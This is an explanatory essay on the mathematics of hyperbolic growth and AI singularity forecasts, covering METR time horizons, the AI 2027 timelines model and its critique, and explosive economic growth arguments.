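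Chess has a widely accepted scale, but the problem remains. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to analyse contests, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating that chess players use is essentially the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that an extra 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Suppose that a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year. Ignoring draws, its progress looks like this:

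| Year | Rating advantage | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

A chess program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its chance of winning levels off. Ord notes that some papers contrast the linear progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, although they could equally call the chess programs' progress exponential. He adds that there may be no fact about which scale is more natural.

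### What survives a change of scale

Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line, but it cannot remove a finite-time singularity. The logarithm of A grows without limit as A does, so if either becomes infinite at a certain date, the other does too. On the curve A = 50/(50 − t), with t in years, A reaches a million 26 minutes before t = 50. Its natural logarithm is only 13.8 at that point, but both become infinite at t = 50.

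Ord calls two measures similar if unbounded growth in either implies unbounded growth in the other. Taking a measure's logarithm or square root, or adding a constant to it, produces a similar measure. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one on the same date, but one can grow superexponentially while the other does not. For example, the exponential of an exponential grows superexponentially, but its logarithm grows only exponentially.

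The growth exponent also depends on the scale. If dA/dt = kA^p and B is A^m for some positive m, then B has the exponent 1 + (p − 1)/m. With p = 1.1, the tenth root of A has an exponent of 2. Both exponents are above 1, so both measures diverge. The larger exponent comes from the change of scale, not from stronger feedback.

Taking the logarithm of a measure can even move the estimated exponent from above 1 to below 1. If A again has an exponent of 1.1 and B is log(A), then dB/dt = k·e^(0.1B), and the local exponent of B is 0.1 × B. This stays below 1 until B reaches 10, when A is about 22,000. Ord concludes that the choice between a measure and its logarithm is not crucial, because the same pattern of returns signals a singularity in both. This is correct as the two measures go to infinity, but researchers estimate exponents over a limited range, where the exponent can be above 1 for the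 measure and below 1 for its logarithm.

A scale with a maximum removes the singularity. If A is 50/(50 − t), then 1 − 1/A is t/50, which rises in a straight line and reaches 1 in year 50. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, applies the same transformation in reverse. He supposes that a perfect chess program has intelligence 1 and that the best program at time t has intelligence t, so progress is steady and ends in perfect play at time 1. Replacing each score I with 1/(1 − I) keeps the programs in the same order, but the best score is now 1/(1 − t), which has a singularity at time 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because the best program at time t + 0.001 is only slightly more intelligent than the best at time t. He bases this judgement on chess, since the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either scale.

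### Coordinate and essential singularities

Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe infinities of this sort. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole contain one infinity at the centre and another at the event horizon, the boundary around the region from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon was a coordinate singularity, which disappears when the same black hole is described in different coordinates. The one at the centre is an essential singularity, which no change of coordinates removes.

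His example of a coordinate singularity in AI is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. If an AI system fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and this rate falls by one percentage point a month, it at first fails once every 10 tasks on average. After five months it fails once in 20, after nine months once in 100, and after ten months never. The average number of tasks per failure rises hyperbolically to infinity, while reliability rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent. Many systems never become perfectly reliable, but perfect reliability is not paradoxical. If the failure rate halved every month instead, it would never reach zero, and the average number of tasks per failure would grow only exponentially.

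The analogy with physics is incomplete because nobody has a measure of intelligence that is independent of the choice of scale. Physicists can calculate measures of curvature that have the same value in all coordinates, and these become infinite at the centre of a black hole but not at its horizon. Any positive measure of capability A, however large, can be replaced by A/(1 + A), which never exceeds 1. If every increasing change of scale is allowed, any singularity in capability can therefore be removed. The importance of an infinity depends on what it would mean in the world. An infinite mean time between failures would mean that mistakes have stopped, but an infinite number of researchers is impossible.

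Generation times are less vulnerable to this problem, because researchers measure them in clock time whatever scale they choose for A. The choice of scale therefore affects only one of the two conditions in Ord's theorem, that the gains in A add up to infinity. It doesn't affect the condition that the generation times add up to a finite total.

A narrow measure can also become infinite while broader ones stay finite. Ord gives computational efficiency as a possible example. With unlimited efficiency, an AI system could solve many problems now out of reach. But much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off on other tasks. AI might therefore still be worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work, even after a singularity in efficiency.

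### What an infinite time horizon would mean

The same question arises for METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI capability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took between one second and 30 hours. They ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted the formula

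chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person takes, and h and β are constants fitted to each system. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so h is the system's 50 per cent time horizon. A one-hour horizon means the system has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the system itself takes.

If β is 1, the odds of success are h/t. A system with a one-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance, of completing a 15-minute task. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. The formula is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model of chess, where the horizon is the system's strength and the task length is its opponent's. Exponential growth in time horizons therefore corresponds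 to linear growth in chess ratings.

As h grows, the chance of success approaches 100 per cent at every task length. With β = 1, a system's success rate on one-hour tasks is 91 per cent if its horizon is ten hours, 99 per cent if it is 100 hours and 99.9 per cent if it is 1,000 hours. Ord therefore compares the time horizon to a mean time between failures. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) supports this comparison using a model in which a system has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. In this model, the success rate halves each time the task length increases by h, and the average time to a failure is 1.44 times the horizon.

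Ord interprets an infinite time horizon as perfect reliability on the benchmark's kinds of task, at any length. The system could still lack abilities that the tasks do not test, such as creativity or learning from few examples. Other systems could also solve much harder problems of the same kinds with much less computing power. He adds that a horizon measures task length, not speed, so a rising horizon seems unlikely to bring the rapidly shrinking generation times that a singularity would require.

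An infinite 50 per cent horizon could mean even less than this. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon for any success rate q as the task length at which the chance of success equals q, assuming that the chance always falls as tasks get longer. If a system instead succeeded at 60 per cent of tasks of every length, its 50 per cent horizon would be infinite, because its chance of success would never fall that low, but it would have no 80 per cent horizon. Ord's interpretation therefore holds only if the horizon becomes infinite at every success rate, as it does in the fitted formula when β stays fixed.

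The people METR timed also failed at times, succeeding in 286 of 558 attempts (51 per cent) in the two groups of longer tasks. An AI system with that success rate at every task length would have an infinite 50 per cent horizon.

Equal proportional increases in a finite horizon can also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and used which systems solved each task to estimate how hard it was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Elsewhere it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

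If a system improved at a constant rate on Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty scale, its horizon would rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then more slowly. If difficulty stopped rising beyond some task length, a finite improvement would make the horizon infinite. Nguyen and Fithian do not find such a plateau among the longest tasks in their data, but they cannot rule one out for even longer tasks.

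Horizons also depend on whose working time is used to measure task length. When Kwa and colleagues gave tasks from their own software to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Switching groups would multiply every horizon by the same constant if this ratio were the same for every task, but it would change the curve's shape if the ratio rose with task length.

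### A capability measure with a ceiling

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to remove the ambiguity by fixing one scale for everyone. They start from an AI system's loss, a measure of its errors, on a set of benchmark tasks. Each task has a positive floor, L*, which stands for error that no system can eliminate. For a single task, their capability measure is minus the logarithm of L/L*, shifted so that it is zero at a reference date when the loss is L_ref:

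I = log(L_ref/L*) − log(L/L*)

If the loss L cannot fall below the floor L*, then L/L* is at least 1 and its logarithm is never negative. The capability measure I therefore has a ceiling of log(L_ref/L*) and cannot become infinite at any date. The ceiling is 0.69 when the reference loss is twice the floor and 2.3 when it is ten times the floor. With several tasks, the ceiling is a weighted average of such terms.

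The main theorem of Jafari and colleagues states that capability diverges in finite time if its speed of growth is at least aI^p, with p above 1, at every level beyond some threshold. The theorem omits a necessary assumption, that capability reaches the threshold, and a system that stalls below it meets the stated condition without diverging. For a system that starts below the threshold, the paper's formula for the latest possible date of divergence also gives a negative time. The conclusion follows if the threshold is positive and capability reaches it, but no system measured on their scale can meet all the conditions, because its capability would have to rise past the scale's ceiling. Their definition of a singularity also includes an infinite speed of growth at a finite level of capability, which the ceiling does not rule out.

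Changing the scale could restore the infinity, but only as a coordinate singularity. If the floor were zero, the quantity I would become infinite when the system stopped making errors. A scale based on the logarithm of the excess loss, L − L*, would become infinite when the loss reached the floor.

Jafari and colleagues also claim that the local growth exponent stays the same when capability I is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it. This is true for multiplication but not for addition. Adding a constant b changes the level of capability but not its speed of growth, which multiplies the exponent by (I + b)/I. The table shows the effect on steady exponential growth, whose exponent is 1 when no constant is added.

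| Original value of I | Exponent for I | Exponent for I + 1 | Exponent for I − 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.995 |

The same exponential growth can thus appear to have an exponent well above or well below 1, depending on where the scale has its zero. Jafari and colleagues fix the zero at the reference date, so researchers who share a reference date will get the same exponent, but a different date will give a different one.

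The error disappears as I goes to infinity, and the paper defines its theoretical exponents in that limit. But its proposed test for a singularity estimates the exponent from recent data at finite values of I, where the error can be large. A measure with a ceiling can't go to infinity, so it never reaches the limit in which the claim would hold.

The later sections address neither problem. The section on testing calculates capability as an increasing function of the drop in loss since the reference date, and this measure also has a ceiling, for the same reason. The abstract lists the choice of capability metric as a limitation, but the paper does not connect this to the ceiling or the added constant.

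### Faster minds, more minds or better minds

Hutter asks what would explode if computing power grew without limit. He imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a virtual world, and compares what the programs would experience with what people outside it would see. The answer depends on how the programs use the extra computing power.

They could use it to speed up themselves and their surroundings equally. They would then notice no change, except that the outside world seemed to slow down. Hutter adds that if the speed-up were hyperbolic, an infinite future for the insiders would fit into a finite time outside.

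Whether the insiders also see a singularity depends on the growth exponent. Let A be their speed, so that they live through A years for each year outside. Suppose that A starts at 1 and that dA/dt = 0.02A², where t is time outside. The speed then becomes infinite after 50 years outside. Dividing the growth equation by A gives growth of 0.02A per year of the insiders' own time, so they see computing improve by a steady 2 per cent a year for ever. After 49 years outside, they have lived through about 196 years.

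In general, measuring time by the insiders' clock lowers the exponent by one, so a change of clock, like a change of scale, can remove some singularities. With p = 3, however, growth is still singular for the insiders. Their speed becomes infinite after 25 years outside, when they have lived through only 50 years.

If the insiders used the computing power to create more minds, no individual would become faster, and Hutter argues that each one's intelligence would stay bounded because its computing power is limited. The society might invent things faster and be more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But Hutter sees no clear evidence that decisions become more intelligent as more individuals take part. This growth in numbers is close to what Ord calls a labour explosion.

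The insiders could also speed up their own thinking but not their surroundings. They would then have more time to think about each observation and would probably make better decisions. But there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from a fixed amount of information by thinking about it for longer.

At first, outsiders could record the insiders' activities and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Hutter suggests that the activity might eventually look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. The outsiders would see an explosion of speed, but after a while they could no longer tell whether intelligence was still increasing. If the computers kept spreading into new matter instead of making better use of a fixed amount, the outsiders would have the more urgent problem of competing with the insiders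 for resources.

Deciding whether intelligence itself had exploded would require a definition of intelligence. Hutter uses one that he developed with Shane Legg, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It gives every agent a score between zero and one, so an infinite score is impossible. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run.

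The rise could be dramatic even with an upper limit. If people score very low, the climb towards the maximum could look like an explosion to them. Near the top, a tiny advantage might decide which agents won a competition for resources. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the maximum, but he cannot rule it out. He thinks this century may bring a technological explosion that deserves the name singularity. He is certain that it would be an explosion of speed, but not that it would be one of intelligence.

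## Hyperbolic curves in forecasts of AI

Forecasters have fitted hyperbolic curves to thousands of years of rough economic data, mostly to judge whether very fast growth is too strange to take seriously. They have also used a few years of test results to extrapolate the abilities of AI systems in this way and predict a date for the singularity.

### An outside view of economic growth

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated a probability of about 80 per cent that by 2100 AI would be driving growth in world output of 20 to 30 per cent a year. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, her colleague Tom Davidson asked whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss such figures. He called growth above 30 per cent a year explosive. At 30 per cent, output doubles every 2.6 years.

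Davidson contrasted the steady growth of the richest economies since the late nineteenth century with the long acceleration of world output. Annual world growth first passed 0.03 per cent around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. Extending this pattern suggests growth of 30 per cent within a few decades. But on a strict hyperbola, each tenfold rise in the growth rate takes a tenth as long as the one before. The rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent took about 500 years, so the rise to 30 per cent should have taken about 50 and ended around 1950.

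Roodman's equation, fitted to the whole series, gives a later date. Davidson used it to forecast the first year of explosive growth instead of the date of infinity. The median forecast is 2043, four years before the median date of infinity, with an 80 per cent range of 2034 to 2065. The first year of explosive growth is a better thing to forecast with a hyperbola, because statisticians could observe growth of 30 per cent.

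Davidson didn't adopt these dates as his forecast, because the link from output to population had broken in rich countries around 1880. He argued that AI able to replace workers would restore that link. The historical curve therefore supports the forecast that growth would probably accelerate again if such AI arrived.

He gave a probability of more than 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and more than one in three that explosive growth would follow if it did. Multiplying the two gives a probability of more than 10 per cent for explosive growth this century. He did not derive either estimate from the fitted curve. The long record is mainly useful for answering the objection that growth of 30 per cent a year is far outside anything the world has seen, since growth of 0.3 per cent and of 3 per cent were also unprecedented when they first occurred.

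Most economists would probably have given a lower figure. In the survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90 per cent likely that growth in output per head would average below 5 per cent a year until 2100. Davidson objects that the survey showed the experts growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not ask about unlikely outcomes. That is a fair criticism, but showing them a 10,000-year series would also have influenced their answers.

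### Explosive growth without a hyperbola

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count a year's growth as explosive only if world output is at least 30 per cent above its highest level in any previous year, which excludes recoveries from a disaster.

Their first argument gives a condition for hyperbolic growth. Suppose machines can do all the work and output is A·K^c, where A is technology, K is the stock of machines and c measures returns to adding more of them. If output grows at rate G and people invest a fixed share of it, machines and research spending also grow at G. Research then sustains technology growth of rG, where r is the research returns ratio, and the growth in machines adds cG to output growth. Output can therefore grow at (r + c)G, which exceeds G if r + c is above 1.

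For the American economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32, from a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The condition then holds if c is above 0.68. If doubling the number of machines doubled output, c would be 1. The returns to research can be much lower in this loop than in the software loop, because output also pays for more machines.

Their second argument needs no technological progress at all. If AI systems can replace workers, a society can expand its workforce as fast as it can build them. With standard assumptions about labour and capital, growth settles above 30 per cent a year if

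cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. Erdil and Besiroglu put the computing needed to match a human brain at about $15,000 per worker, using 2023 hardware prices and a rough estimate of what the brain does. The condition then requires s to be at least 20 per cent, which is within the normal historical range. The weakest part is the assumption that software could match the brain's efficiency.

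Growth in this second model is explosive but exponential, so output never becomes infinite. A forecast of explosive growth can therefore be right even if growth is not hyperbolic.

Erdil and Besiroglu also considered nine counterarguments, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and a preference for goods made by people. They found none decisive, and complained that many critics name a bottleneck without estimating how much growth it would permit. Even if land or energy capped output at 100 times today's level, for example, the economy could grow by 30 per cent a year for more than 17 years. Regulation worried them more, but they thought blocking growth would usually require lasting coordination between governments.

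They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warned against confidence in that estimate because it extends economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Their estimate and Davidson's are judgements about AI, politics and bottlenecks that cannot be settled by fitting an exponent.

### A fixed fraction off each doubling

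Forecasts of AI capability rely more directly on a curve. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the scenario's dates. It forecasts when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that could do any coding task the company's best engineer could, but much faster and more cheaply.

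The simpler of their two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizons. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success in March 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45 per cent probability to constant doubling times, 45 per cent to a "superexponential" option in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and 10 per cent to doublings that get longer. Jurkovic gave the same three options 50, 40 and 10 per cent.

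The superexponential option is a hyperbola. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take

T + dT + d²T + … = T/(1 − d)

Since d equals 2^(1−p), it also fixes the growth exponent p. The table shows what this means when the first doubling takes four months.

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Growth exponent p | Months to a thousandfold rise | Months to a millionfold rise | Months to infinity |
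| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally long | 1 | 40 | 80 | never |
| 5% shorter | 1.07 | 32 | 51 | 80 |
| 10% shorter | 1.15 | 26 | 35 | 40 |
| 15% shorter | 1.23 | 21 | 26 | 27 |

With Lifland and Jurkovic's doubling time of 4.5 months and the 10 per cent reduction, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028.

Their forecast needs only a finite horizon, however. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would require a horizon of ten working years on METR's tasks, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. Ten working years is about 16 doublings from a horizon of 15 minutes. Those doublings take 73 months if the doubling time is constant and 37 if each is 10 per cent shorter than the last. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold takes 45 months in the first case and 29 in the second. The choice of curve moves the date by three years for Lifland and by a little over one for Jurkovic.

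These figures leave out the effect of AI on research. In the full model, better AI speeds up research progress whichever curve applies, so even the "exponential" option accelerates in calendar time. The model also adds several months for making the systems fast and cheap enough. Lifland's median date from this method was August 2027.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, the pseudonymous physicist titotal published a long critique of the forecast. One of its objections was that the date at which the curve reaches infinity does not depend on the starting horizon. The formula T/(1 − d) does not contain that horizon, so the curve reaches infinity at the end of 2028 whether AI systems begin at 15 minutes or at 15 nanoseconds. Starting 60 billion times lower delays reaching Lifland's ten-year threshold by only eight months, compared with more than 13 years if the doubling time were constant.

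AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the arithmetic but objects that the comparison shortens the horizon without lengthening the doubling time. Both should change if acceleration depends on what systems can already do. On the same 10 per cent curve, a doubling at 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and getting from there to 15 minutes would take 159 years.

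This defence is mathematically correct, because changing a hyperbola's level while keeping its growth rate gives a different curve. But a forecaster who uses the formula then needs good estimates of both the current doubling time and d, since the present level of capability cannot be used to check them.

titotal also asked what would cause the final stage. On the 10 per cent curve, the horizon rises from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. Computing power and training data would hardly change in that time, and the model counts any acceleration of research by AI separately. The objection resembles Ord's argument about generation times. It is strong against the infinity but has little effect on the forecast. With a minimum doubling time of a month, the horizon would pass ten working years only a few days later than before.

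A more damaging objection is that many different curves fit the data. titotal fitted two curves to METR's early results, each with three adjustable constants, and could hardly tell the fits apart. One became infinite by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months by then. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data, and based its case mainly on two conceptual arguments.

The first argument concerns a system that is better than people at tasks of every length. Such a system would have an infinite horizon, as Kwa and colleagues suggested when they introduced the measure. If developers could build it with a finite amount of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point before they built it. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic had doubted that horizons would ever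 become infinite, because success rates might keep falling as tasks got longer.

The response explains the change of view with an example in which human programmers work 100 times faster. If a programmer has at least a 2 per cent chance of succeeding at a task and can recognise success, 100 attempts give at least about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding once. This is above 80 per cent for tasks of any length, so the horizon is infinite. The example assumes that the chance of success on one attempt does not fall towards zero for very long tasks.

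Even if horizons do become infinite, doubling times may not be shrinking now. Growth could stay exponential until shortly before then. The response concedes this but calls such a late change unlikely.

The second argument is meant to fill this gap. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends largely on specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks depends mostly on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. The same few skills help at every level of a long project, so improving them should make later doublings easier. This is plausible for people, but whether AI systems acquire these skills in the same way is an empirical question.

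Lifland tested the shape against his intuition by estimating how hard different increases would be, without first calculating what his answers implied for d. Comparing increases measured in hours with those measured in weeks gave a d of 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. By his estimates, a constant fraction is too aggressive for short tasks and too cautious for long ones.

### Corrections and the AI Futures Model

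Some of titotal's other criticisms led to corrections. The code was supposed to model AI gradually speeding up research, from 1.1 times the normal rate to 8.5 times. Halfway through, it gave a multiplier of 3.06, but Lifland had intended 1.87. Extended back in time, the mistaken rule also implied that AI had once made research slower than it would have been without AI. Correcting the rule made the median forecast date nine months later.

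In May 2025, Lifland had also changed the model so that the superexponential curve applied from the start in only a quarter of simulations and became more likely as horizons grew. He also treated the size of the reduction in each doubling as uncertain. With all the corrections, his median forecast for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

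The project also found a mistake in a widely shared graph from *AI 2027*. The caption described each doubling of the horizon as 15 per cent easier, but the code had applied the reduction to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. The resulting curve was still singular, but near the end it was steeper than any hyperbola, and the forecasting model had not produced it. Members of the project had compared new METR results with this graph and found them consistent. According to the response, the results would have looked even more favourable against the actual model, which predicted lower horizons for 2025, and they were evidence more about the speed of doubling than about its acceleration.

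The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier model in December. It moved the median for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because it better represented AI's effect on research. The new model kept the hyperbola. The project now thought its original 45 per cent weight on superexponential horizon growth had been too low, and its central value for d became 0.92.

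In this model the horizon becomes infinite at a particular amount of effective compute, so the date depends on how fast effective compute grows. With steady growth, a first doubling of 5.75 months, the middle of the project's estimate for late 2025, would make the horizon infinite in 72 months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, and the middle of that range would reduce the 72 months to 53. A few months of new data can therefore shift the date by about a year and a half without any change to the theory.

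### Faster exponential or hyperbola

Kwa and colleagues originally found that 50 per cent horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later, which is between ten and eleven doublings.

If the next doubling takes 4.5 months and doubling times are constant, those past doublings should have taken about four years. If each was 10 per cent shorter than the one before, they should have taken nearly eight. The actual figure is between these, so doubling times shrank, but by less than 10 per cent each time. A single change of pace would also explain the figure, if doublings took about seven months until 2024 and less time afterwards.

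METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with more long tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Growth is faster for later starting dates, as it would be on a hyperbola, but a shift from one exponential to a faster one would produce the same pattern. Doubling times of 131 and 89 days amount to annual increases of about sevenfold and seventeenfold, so even the rate of an exponential depends heavily on which systems the forecaster includes.

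*METR Time Horizons* interprets the revised data as a temporary acceleration in the horizon's growth, from about threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold. It attributes this to the expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from success and failure on tasks. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of the computing budget, developers can no longer expand it faster than the budget itself. On this view, the horizon's growth should slow again in 2026 or 2027, whereas hyperbolic growth would keep accelerating.

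METR measured a time horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. Every curve in this table passes through both points.

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | First doubling (months) | Horizon in August 2025 (hours) | Date of infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally long | 3.3 | 3.5 | none |
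| 5% shorter | 3.6 | 3.3 | early 2031 |
| 10% shorter | 3.8 | 3.1 | spring 2028 |
| 15% shorter | 4.1 | 2.9 | mid-2027 |

METR's figure for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was about 3.6 hours, which is closest to the exponential. But the values in the third column differ by only about 20 per cent. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method and lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The uncertainty in each measurement is even larger, because few of the tasks are long enough to test the best systems. The data therefore show that growth has been faster since 2024, but they are not precise enough to show which curve it follows.

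Newer results do not settle whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic, because the latest systems exceed what METR's tasks can reliably measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new systems, gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. A one-hour horizon reaches 16 hours after only four doublings. If the first doubling takes four months, an exponential gets there in 16 months and the 10 per cent hyperbola in just under 14, so the measurements become unreliable before the two curves have clearly separated.

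*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* looks for a singularity in the slope that describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer in METR's data. If the slope keeps getting flatter, it could reach zero at a finite date, and task length would no longer affect success. The author finds an infinite horizon plausible on these grounds but admits that the trend is noisy. The trend became statistically significant across companies only when Claude Opus 4.5 was added. The author recommends extrapolating the horizon instead of the slope.

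Horizons on other tasks have also outpaced forecasts. *Think Fast*, a study using data up to April 2026, measured the time horizon of AI systems working without written reasoning, and predicted that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the September 2026 model's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. This is evidence against the earlier forecast, but one unexpectedly good system is consistent with a jump, a faster exponential or a hyperbola. GPT-6 Astra is also close to the limit of what this task suite can measure, so it will be even harder to tell which curve its successors fit.

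### Using the fit

A well-supported hyperbola would still be useful to a forecaster, even if no horizon ever becomes infinite. If doubling times keep getting shorter, an exponential based on the average past doubling time will predict every future milestone too late. The direction of this error is easier to establish than its size, so someone planning for a particular ability should allow for it arriving earlier than the exponential predicts.

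The date at which the curve reaches infinity is much less certain, because it depends heavily on d. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that date is 30 months away when d is 0.85, 45 months when d is 0.9, 90 months when d is 0.95 and more than 37 years when d is 0.99. Nobody has measured d accurately enough to choose among these values, and its central value in the AI Futures Model is based largely on judgement.

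A hyperbola can also make a forecast look more precise than it is. Lifland's 80 per cent range for the horizon that a superhuman coder needs runs from one month to 1,200 years. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the ends of this range are reached 62 months apart. On the 10 per cent hyperbola they are reached only 13 months apart, because the curve passes nearly all large horizons shortly before the date at which it becomes infinite. The range of dates is narrower even though the forecaster knows no more about the required ability.

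The date by which the model must fail is useful because anyone can check it. With the April 2025 constants, and no help from AI research, a finite horizon in 2029 would refute the 10 per cent curve. The test works only if the forecaster keeps the original constants. Revising T and d after each new result is reasonable for someone who wants the best current estimate, but it can postpone the date of failure indefinitely.

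Earlier checks depend on better measurements. For October 2026, the original constants give an 80 per cent horizon of about 9 hours on the hyperbola and 5 on the exponential. METR's 50 per cent horizons are typically four to six times as long, so both predictions imply 50 per cent horizons above the 16 hours that its tasks can measure reliably. The exponential and the 10 per cent hyperbola meet at 12 hours in February 2026, but a year later the exponential gives 144 hours and the hyperbola about 680. To tell them apart, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person between several weeks and several months.

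## Proposed definitions and how precise they are

Events can prove Lifland and Jurkovic wrong about the superhuman coder, because they described what such a system would have to do. A date for the singularity needs a similar description. Writers have proposed four main kinds: growth to infinity, a threshold that some measure must pass, a limit on what people can predict, and an event such as the arrival of superhuman AI. Four questions help to compare them:

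- *Is there a definite quantity?* "Machines become more intelligent" is not testable until someone chooses a measure.
- *Could finite data show that it has happened?* Nobody will ever have an infinite record.
- *Does it match what people claim?* A definition should cover at least one of Sandberg's three main clusters of meaning: accelerating change, a limit on prediction, or an intelligence explosion.
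- *Does it exclude trivial cases?* If a pocket calculator or an ordinary year of economic growth already satisfies a definition, it is too weak.

### Infinity by a finite date

A definition based on infinity doesn't require choosing a numerical threshold. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. When the weak singularity happens depends on how machines are compared with humans. But a quantity that approaches infinity passes every finite level, so Kendiukhov concludes that a strong singularity implies every other kind.

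This is true only when the levels use the same measure, since infinite processor speed would not guarantee that machines could do everything people can. A strong singularity also does not imply an inflexion point, which is nearly its opposite.

The strong definition also leaves the date as uncertain as before, as Kendiukhov's own model shows. Let A be the intelligence of machines, starting at 1, and I the intelligence of people on the same scale. People design the machines until A reaches I, and then machines take over:

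dA/dt = kIA while A is below I, and dA/dt = kA² afterwards

Growth is exponential at the rate g = kI in the first stage, which lasts ln(I)/g years, and hyperbolic in the second, which lasts 1/g years. As an illustration, Kendiukhov measures intelligence by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, so g is about 0.46 per year. Comparing a supercomputer with a mid-range estimate of the brain's computing power gives an I of 100. The weak singularity then comes after ten years and the strong one just over two years later.

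The gap between the two dates is the same whatever the value of I, so any error in the first date shifts the second by the same amount. The estimates of the brain's power that Kendiukhov cites run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, against 10^17 for the supercomputer. Machine intelligence becomes infinite 42 years after the paper appeared if the highest estimate is used, and about 15 years before it if the lowest is used. Kendiukhov points out that a tenfold error in I moves the date by less than five years, which is a fair defence of a forecast made in decades or centuries. But the strong definition still requires comparing machines with people.

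Kendiukhov accepts that machine intelligence cannot really become infinite but, like Johansen and Sornette, treats the infinity in the model as a sign of a change of regime. That is a good reason to use such a model, but not to define the singularity by the part of the model that will fail. Kendiukhov is also wrong to say that modeling extreme acceleration requires a finite-time singularity, because double exponential growth accelerates without one, and the same paper gives an equation for it.

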